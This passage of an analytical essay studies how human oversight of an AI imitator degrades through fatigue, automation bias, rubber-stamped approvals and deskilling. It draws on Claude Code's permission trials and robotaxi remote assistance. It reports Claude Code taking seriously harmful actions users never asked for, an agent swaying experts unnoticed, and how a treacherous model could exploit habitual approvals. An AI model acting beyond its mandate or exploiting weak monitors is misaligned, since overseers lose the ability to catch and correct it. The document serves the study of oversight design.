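**Rotation and shift limits.** Most of the classic decline in attention happens within half an hour, so someone who monitors a screen should hand over to a relief worker at least that often. If the relief worker has nothing else to do, this doubles the cost of a round-the-clock seat from $437,000 to $874,000 a year. A demonstrator with one question a day gains little from rotation, because she already has hours of rest between questions, and each change brings in someone who knows less about the current clients. Rotation makes more sense at the start, when the imitator asks about almost everything and her work is as continuous as a monitor's.

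The firm can pay someone to stay awake at night. Eight hours a night is 2,912 hours a year, which costs about $146,000 at the $50 an hour assumed for a staffed seat and $29,000 at the $10 assumed for someone on call at home. With one question a day, spread evenly over the clock, about 121 a year arrive at night, so the firm pays about $960 extra for each answer from someone already awake. If the decision can wait half an hour, the person at home can wake up fully before answering, at no extra cost in wages. The firm could also employ someone in a time zone where it is daytime, but the imitator would then learn from a mixture of people.

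Sending a summary of the client's history, recent actions and reason for asking with each query should help the demonstrator get her bearings faster, but she has to read it. Suppose the briefing raises the time per question from one minute to five. With one question a day, wages don't rise, because she would otherwise be waiting, but the client waits four minutes longer. With 1,000 questions a day, the work grows from 1,000 minutes to 5,000, so the firm needs at least four seats instead of one, at an extra cost of about $1.3 million a year. The briefing should also leave out the imitator's best guess, because seeing it would turn her into an approver.

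**Planted test cases.** Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots an inserted picture learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

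Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 cases with feedback, either scattered or in a block, raised the share of real targets they found. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, scattered test cases raised detection from 68% to 76% without a significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common rather than from the feedback.

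However, it did not extend to other targets. In another experiment, 67 people looked for either a T or an O, but the planted cases each person saw contained only one of the two letters. People found more of that letter and no more of the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted cases directed people's gaze towards similar-looking items and did not make them search more thoroughly. Similarly, planted questions about food allergies might make a demonstrator better at noticing allergies but no better at noticing a forged request from somebody posing as a client. A firm can't plant examples of a danger that nobody has thought of, and a treacherous model's one false prediction could easily be of that kind.

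When the demonstrator is idle, test cases use time the firm has already paid for. One test an hour, at a minute each, takes 24 minutes a day. On a busy seat, tests can lengthen waits. If the firm adds one test for every five real questions, as in the first experiment, a seat with 1,000 real questions a day gets 1,200 in total, and the mean wait rises from about 2.3 minutes to 5 unless real questions go first.

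Planted test cases should mostly be unusual ones. Random checks on ordinary decisions, like those in the mentor design of Plaut and colleagues, would keep the demonstrator in practice but make unusual cases rarer among her questions. In the last row of the table, checking a random 1% of decisions would reduce the share of unusual questions from 50% to about 1%. Planting unusual cases may still make her quicker to see a problem where there is none. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

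Hospitals often have a second person examine each scan independently. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared this with planted cases and found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection any more than a second examination did. Evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. For a firm with one question a day, a second demonstrator on call would double the standby cost of every answer.

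## A controlled trial and usage data: approvals that become automatic

Even a rested, alert person may give a bad answer if a machine has suggested it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and discount evidence against them. Aviation researchers described it first, and others later found it in hospitals, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. An approver always has a recommendation to accept, unlike a demonstrator who fills in a blank form. Some of the best recent evidence about approvers comes from Claude Code, a programming tool. Its maker used to ask people to approve nearly every step, but largely stopped after testing how well they did it.

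### What wrong advice does to experts

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made twelve of the other forty wrong.

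| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so these figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

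Training people to be critical of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

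Reading a wrong recommendation probably did more harm than that, because only half the cases had one and about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the whole loss came from those physicians on those cases, they lost about 40 points per case.

Other studies have found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. In studies of experts doing their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists and physicians were also experts doing familiar work, but no patient depended on their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary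 with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. A travel agent who will lose a client over a bad answer might therefore resist bad advice better than these volunteers.

### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for a user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for permission before every file change and command. The user read each request and clicked to approve or refuse it.

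Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a trial of how well people do this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text was different.

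Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
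|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped whenever either the tester or the check flagged a command would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The tester would have added about half a percentage point to what the check caught alone. A person might add more if shown only the few commands that the check marked as doubtful, but the trial didn't test that.

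Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline resembles the one in the vigilance experiments, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the testers would have caught only about 179 of the 1,053 commands.

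Each tester got only one dangerous command, so the comparison is also between different people. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets through more prompts in an hour, so careless testers may have been more common among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

### What people do on their own projects

Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that approvals are automatic, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 commands were harmless. But testers who had seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands, little better than the 3% someone would catch by refusing 3% of prompts at random.

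Users' settings are stronger evidence that they didn't want to approve each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. The share with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used a setting to bypass the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

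People also become more willing to skip approvals as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the program more often, especially on complex tasks. They were still supervising, but by monitoring the program rather than approving each action.

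When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole piece of work, the same users reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Plans come up less often, and they involve decisions on which the user probably has an opinion. But plans must also need changing more often, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

Some of the decline in careful checking may not be caused by AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 software developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agents. Without that second group, the change would have looked like rubber-stamping caused by agents.

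### Removing the prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already used the phrase "approval fatigue" in March 2026, when it introduced the automated check and put the approval rate at 93%. At first, users had to turn the check on. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began to extend it to most of its other Claude apps. Large business customers could still choose when to switch. The person is now a backup who gets the approval prompts again if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

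The company gave safety and convenience as its reasons for the change. The check had caught far more dangerous commands than people had. Among business users, those who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests (code changes ready for colleagues to review). Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer told her, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time."

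Even careless approval costs money. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds of a $50-an-hour programmer's time. A million prompts would then cost about $69,000. At the testers' average rate, the programmers would catch 136 of the 1,000 dangerous commands, at about $510 each. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, they would catch 50, at nearly $1,400 each. An employer who saw these costs would want to replace the approvers even if nobody had complained about having to click.

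The customers Vorwerck interviewed dropped human checks on routine steps but kept them where a mistake would be serious or personal. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and business-software company, goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. Two engineers at other companies personally approve some or all messages and reviews that go to other people. Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

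This is a documented case of a firm removing a human check because it was inconvenient and ineffective. It would be much harder to show that a demonstrator is ineffective. Anthropic could give the testers and the program the same dangerous commands and count how many each caught, because everyone agreed in advance on the right answer. The right answer to an imitator's question is whatever the demonstrator would choose, so a firm can't score a replacement without asking her.

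### How far to trust these figures

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work. The vendor paid the testers to complete a coding study in somebody else's environment, where they would lose nothing if a file was deleted. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Chance is a smaller concern, since with 1,053 testers it could plausibly move the figure by only about two percentage points either way.

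Because each tester was given only one planted command, the trial also can't show whether 14% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could deal with the first by hiring careful people, but the second would require changing the job. Several planted commands per person would have shown which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people accept the automated check. The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands each side refused, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The March article partly fills this gap with data on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, where the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded then that for somebody who reviews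 every action carefully, the check is "arguably a regression". The check did much better than the average user, but the evidence doesn't show that it would do better than a careful one.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the risk was the same. For example, suppose that 100,000 sessions of each type included 63 harmful ones, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automated ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

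The 25% increase in pull requests has a similar weakness, because nobody assigned users to the automated check at random. If those who chose it were already submitting 10% more pull requests than others, the check would account for an increase of about 14%. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of such tools, accepted that constant requests for approval don't make people safer, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The direction of the trial's result is believable, since few people who have clicked through dozens of harmless prompts would expect the next one to be different. Even if the gap were smaller in real work, the check would still do better unless most users turned out to be careful.

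### Approving a step and choosing an action

Permission prompts encourage automatic approval in ways that the imitator's questions don't. They come up on routine steps, nearly all have the same right answer, and users can answer them with one click. The imitator's questions become rarer and less routine as it learns, and the travel agent has to at least recall who the client is to fill in her four answers about a restaurant. The closest comparison in Anthropic's data is the plan, which users often reject, though a plan is still a proposal to approve or reject rather than a question to answer.

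If the form already contains the imitator's best guess, most of this protection disappears, because the demonstrator can confirm the whole answer with one click, as she would a permission prompt. Even if she reads the guess, it will probably influence her. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it did undergraduates, though the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it.

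*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a trial that measured the effect on decisions with no single right answer, the kind a demonstrator makes. Fifty specialists in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent, each between two defensible options. For each choice, the researchers secretly assigned the agent one of the options at random, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

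The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An uninfluenced choice would match a coin toss half the time, so this rate would be expected if they adopted the agent's view in 72% of decisions and decided for themselves in the other 28%, matching by chance in half of those. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A firm therefore can't rely on asking its demonstrator whether suggestions sway her.

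KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the trial was small, its farms were fictional, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those with it, and the agent cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. Following the agent was therefore a reasonable way to get a sound analysis, but a poor way to find out what the specialists themselves would have done, which is all an imitator needs to know.

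### Learning from its own guesses

Suppose the demonstrator would send a certain client to a starred restaurant on 40% of nights. The imitator has seen few answers and estimates 60%, so its form always suggests a star. Let s be the share of questions on which she simply accepts the suggestion, and take s = 0.72 from the trial. The share of nights on which she now chooses a star is

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.40 = 83%.

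The imitator treats these answers as evidence of her taste and moves its estimate towards 83%. Its error grows from 20 percentage points to 43, and the form keeps suggesting a star.

Whenever s is above one half, the imitator's initial guess can sustain itself in this way, even if the demonstrator would never choose the guessed action unprompted. At s = 0.72, such an action appears in 72% of her answers. A suggestion without an argument might well have a smaller effect than Claude Code's advocacy did, and she would probably resist one that was obviously wrong. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

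A designer could instead vary the suggestions, showing each option as often as the imitator predicts she will choose it. The errors would then shrink slowly, with 72% of the previous error remaining each time the imitator re-estimated her taste from a new batch of answers. Reducing the error to a tenth of its original size would take seven batches, whereas blank forms would remove it in one, apart from chance variation.

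Suggestions could do the most damage when one of the imitator's models is treacherous. Suppose the correct model and a treacherous one have equal weight, and the treacherous model gives a harmful action a probability of 0.999 while the correct model gives it 0.001. Because the models disagree, the imitator asks the demonstrator. If the form is blank, she chooses something else, and the odds shift against the treacherous model by a factor of 999. If the form suggests the harmful action and she clicks "yes" out of habit, the odds shift in its favour by the same factor. The correct model then drops out of the kept set after one such answer if α is 0.01, or after five if α is 10^-14, as in the travel agency example.

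The theorems about questions and the kept set don't rule this out, because they hold even for a demonstrator who breaks the fairness condition by leaning towards suggestions. The correct model of such a demonstrator predicts that she will follow suggestions.

Pre-filled answers would also give the employer a misleading reason to dismiss her. If a is the share of questions on which her own choice would match the suggestion, the share on which she appears to agree is

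s + (1 − s) × a.

If the demonstrator approved 72% of the imitator's guesses automatically (s = 0.72), and the guesses matched her own choices 90% of the time, her manager would see 97% agreement. He would also see 97% if she approved 95% automatically (s = 0.95) and the guesses matched only 40% of the time. The manager therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether the imitator has learned her judgement or she has stopped using it.

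One remedy is to let her choose before she sees the guess. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the trial of specialists suggest that agents ask for the user's position first. Choosing first isn't enough by itself, because specialists in that trial who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. The software would also have to record her original answer and learn from that one, even if she changed it after seeing the guess.

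Leaving out the imitator's guess is simpler, and it wastes little time when questions are rare. If seeing the guess saves 20 seconds per question, a demonstrator who gets ten questions a day saves about three minutes, which the firm has already paid for. With 1,000 questions a day at a minute each, it would save more than five and a half hours of work and cut the average wait from 2.3 minutes to about 35 seconds. A firm would therefore be most tempted to show guesses in the early months, when questions are most frequent, but that is also when the guesses are worst and the imitator learns the most from the demonstrator's answers.

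## Studies over months and years: how the person's own judgement changes

Even a rested demonstrator with a blank form may answer a question differently than she did when the firm hired her. She may be inconsistent or out of practice, or she may have changed her mind, but the imitator receives only her answers, not the reason they differ. Nobody has followed a demonstrator for years, so the evidence on this drift comes mainly from doctors and people who grade the output of AI models.

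### The same case twice

Experts who see a case twice often disagree with themselves. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 118 American pathologists diagnosed slides of skin biopsies, then diagnosed the same slides again at least eight months later. The slides came in a new order the second time, and the pathologists weren't told they had seen them before. Each diagnosis fell into one of five classes, from harmless moles to clearly invasive melanoma. The pathologists chose the same class both times for 66.9% of the slides. They repeated 82.6% of their diagnoses in the most serious class and 76.7% in the least serious, but only 35.2% in the class for moderately abnormal moles. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult slides, so pathologists are probably more consistent in ordinary work.

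Other experts were more consistent on other tasks. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists who had just learned to score a tumour marker against fixed cut-offs repeated 95.9% of their scores at one cut-off and 91.4% at another. But they repeated the test the next day and may have remembered some samples.

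Inconsistency in the demonstrator's answers doesn't by itself harm the imitator, which copies how often she gives each answer. If she chooses A nine times in ten, two of her answers to the same question will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even if that frequency never changes. Low agreement after eight months is therefore weak evidence of drift.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If her chance of choosing A stays at nine in ten, she switches from A to B on 9% of repeated questions and from B to A on another 9%. If it has fallen to three in ten, she switches from A to B on 63% and from B to A on only 3%.

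### Out of practice

The classic argument that automation erodes the skills it depends on comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine running, but the operator now gets less practice. Later operators would also lack the first operators' experience of running the plant by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the automated systems that most rarely need someone to step in may require the greatest investment in operator training.

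Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

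The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and because the study was observational, it can't show that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with more time for other patients. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first. On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below their earlier unaided rate, though the difference could be due to chance. This pattern fits a loss of skill for which the software only partly compensated, but it also fits a change in patients or workload that affected days with and without the software alike.

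In a reply under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors might have redirected their skill, for instance by putting less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

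Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found more with the software, but neither group showed a significant lasting change. For the experienced group, the results do not rule out a fall to about 23%.

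Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The demonstrator is more like the Polish doctors in this respect, because the imitator keeps working alongside her.

She gets much less practice than either group, though, because all these doctors still performed whole colonoscopies. Her situation is closer to that of the accountants described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

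Skills seem to fade at very different rates in different fields. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a forgetting rate to data from each of four fields. Airline pilots have the slowest rate, and the fastest is about 25 times theirs. These estimates are rough, and one relies on the disputed Polish result. Even so, a firm can't safely copy its practice schedule from another occupation.

Replacing the demonstrator may be harder than keeping her in practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After they adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. A travel agent who joins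 the firm after the imitator has taken over routine bookings may never develop the intuition that the firm wants the imitator to copy.

### Standards that move

People can also change their view of what a good answer is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals grade the outputs of a language model that picked out names from tweets. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much outputs varied, both wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. Several others added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake.

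Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more grading would have stopped it, because people adapted their criteria to whatever outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) considers whether evaluators who show a similar pattern are sensibly updating their beliefs or responding to quirks of the particular outputs, which would be less troubling. Shankar's participants graded for only minutes, so the study can't show how far someone's standards would move in a year.

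This kind of drift could affect a demonstrator even if her form is blank, because she sees the imitator's past choices in each client's history. If it often sends a client to restaurants she would once have thought slightly too noisy, she may come to regard them as normal. Her next answers would then confirm the imitator's habit. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term mis-skilling for a distorted ability people acquire by absorbing a machine's errors.

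In Anthropic's trial, specialists mostly adopted the agent's preferences, but each completed only one analysis, so the trial doesn't show whether they kept those preferences afterwards.

### Two years of answers in one imitator

Suppose the demonstrator chooses A 90% of the time in year one and 30% of the time in year two, in the same kind of situation. If she answers equally often in both years, a model that assumes constant odds and weighs all her answers equally will estimate that she chooses A 60% of the time, which is wrong for both years. As questions become rarer, the older answers dominate the estimate. With 100 answers from year one and 20 from year two, the estimate is 80%, much closer to her old rate than to her newer one.

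A model whose odds change at New Year fits better. After ten answers in each year, it gives her actual choices about 60 times the probability that the constant 60% model does. But it has less prior weight, because it has to specify a second rate and a date. If there are ten possible rates and 100 possible dates, it might start with a thousandth of the constant model's weight. It would then need about 34 answers, half from each year, to outweigh the constant model.

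The imitator will get those answers only if it asks for them, and whether it asks depends on α, the number that determines how many models it keeps. Suppose two models remain at the start of year two. The steady one always gives A a probability of 90%, and the changing one now switches to 30%. They made identical predictions throughout year one, so the steady model still has a thousand times the weight of the changing one.

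- If α is 0.01, the changing model is not in the kept set. The imitator sees no disagreement, asks nothing and continues to choose A nine times in ten.
- If α is 10^-14, as at the travel agency, the imitator keeps both models. The lowest probabilities are 30% for A and 10% for B, so it asks the demonstrator about 60% of these decisions. The steady model drops out after about 38 answers.

With the smaller α, she also has to answer more questions when her odds haven't changed, because the imitator can't know that without asking. It needs about 32 answers to discard a model that predicted a switch. If the designers include a possible switch on each of 100 dates, she answers about 3,200 questions about this one kind of situation, even if her odds never change. After the last of those dates, the imitator could again miss a change in her odds.

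### Which version of her to copy

Once the imitator has detected a change, it could follow the demonstrator as she was, as she is, or as she would be after careful reflection. The formal design follows her as she is, if one of the kept models describes the change. That is the wrong choice if the firm hired her for expertise that has since faded. Freezing the imitator at year one would preserve her old skill, but the imitator would miss anything she has learned since.

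Christiano proposes predicting a person's reflective judgement, meaning what they would say after long thought. To train and check such predictions, the firm would have to pay the demonstrator to think at length about at least some cases, because her quick answers to ordinary questions wouldn't be enough.

The professionals who graded the language model didn't agree on this either. Some changed their earlier grades to fit their new standards. One gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An imitator that learned from those grades would copy a standard the person no longer held.

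It is easiest to tell whether a person's judgement has declined or improved when there is an outside measure of success. Finding adenomas helps to prevent cancer, so a doctor who finds fewer in similar patients has got worse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from 2025, discusses a three-year study at one centre with more than 4,700 matched cases. Unaided detection did not fall after the centre introduced detection software, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even without the software. The research team included developers of the software, but their result shows why a firm shouldn't assume that every change in a demonstrator's judgement is a decline.

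For the travel agent, the only outside measure is whether clients stay with the firm. The firm could show her pairs of her answers, one old and one new, without dates, give her time to think, and ask which she prefers. If she prefers the old ones, she has probably lost some skill. If she prefers the new ones, she may have learned something, but she may also have absorbed the imitator's habits, so a colleague who has never worked with it should judge the pairs too.

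Some lost skills no longer matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they don't need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. This is less reassuring for a demonstrator, because the imitator asks her only when it can't predict what she would do.

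### Testing, practice and forgetting

Repeating old questions is a cheap way to measure drift. *Pathology review in cancer research* recommends removing any marks that would let the expert recognise a case, changing the order and leaving a gap between the two readings. Fifty repeated questions every three months, at a minute each, would take the demonstrator 200 minutes a year, which she can fit into idle time at no extra cost. If her chance of choosing A on each question is still 90%, the firm should see four or five switches in each direction per batch. If it has fallen to 30%, the firm should see about 31 switches from A to B and one or two the other way. A fall to 80% would produce about nine switches from A to B and four from B to A, a difference that could easily be chance, so the test would catch only large changes quickly.

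To preserve the skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. An agency whose imitator makes 1,000 decisions a day could have the demonstrator make all of them on one day a month. A round-the-clock seat could handle the work without extra wages, though clients would wait longer for answers that day. The imitator would also gain 1,000 recent answers. Nobody has shown that such practice works, and Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. Routine decisions may also be poor practice for the unusual ones that the imitator asks about.

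Employing several demonstrators helps if they drift in different directions, but they may drift together, because they all see the same imitator's work. Correcting for each person's habits is hard. In *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, 15 pathologists estimated a marker of tumour growth and disagreed widely. Four months later they disagreed just as much about the same tumours, and adjusting each person's figures by an individual correction factor didn't help. It might be more useful to employ someone who does the same job entirely by hand, as a standard of comparison. At $50 an hour, she would cost about $87,500 a year, less the value of the work she does.

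The imitator could also give old answers less weight. If an answer loses half its weight every three months and the demonstrator answers at a steady rate, the estimate at the end of year two is 34% instead of 60%, close to her current 30%. But with one answer a week about a client, the imitator never has more than the equivalent of about 19 full-weight answers, and the travel-agency program needed about 140 to discard a wrong model. To maintain that much evidence, the demonstrator would have to answer about seven questions a week about every client for as long as the program ran. The designers would also need a new proof that the correct model is unlikely ever to drop out, because the existing proof assumes that old answers keep their full weight.

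Fading weakens rare lessons as well. If the demonstrator refused a forged request two years ago, that answer would now have 1/256 of the weight of a new one. The designers could exempt such answers from fading, but somebody would have to decide which of her old answers she still stands by.

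## Deployed fleets: remote assistance for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, already pay people to answer queries from their cars around the clock, though nobody has hired a demonstrator to answer queries from an AI imitator. The companies call this work remote assistance because the staff advise a car from a distance without steering it. The largest public record comes from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

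Much of that record exists because US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff in February 2026. The companies don't agree on what the job resembles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, with the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it sends a request.

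### How a car asks

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request, and the system assigns it to a free agent certified for that kind of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a shared pool and may next help a different car.

The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent to reply. According to McNamara, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before the reply arrives. It can also refuse advice. In one of his examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

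Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, so an agent may have the answer ready by the time the car needs it. The imitator that queries a demonstrator has no such lead time, because it sends each query only at the step where it needs the answer. The drawback of early requests is that an agent may be studying one that the car has already resolved while another car waits.

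The work varies between companies. At May Mobility and Motional, the car can propose a plan for a person to approve, and that person faces the same temptation to click "yes" as Anthropic's testers did. Tesla's staff can take the controls as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February its staff had used it only in training.

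### Who answers

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. A senior group, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence and training in American road rules. Waymo says that using several sites protects against one of them failing, but it also helps cover the night shift, because 2 a.m. in Phoenix is 5 p.m. in Manila.

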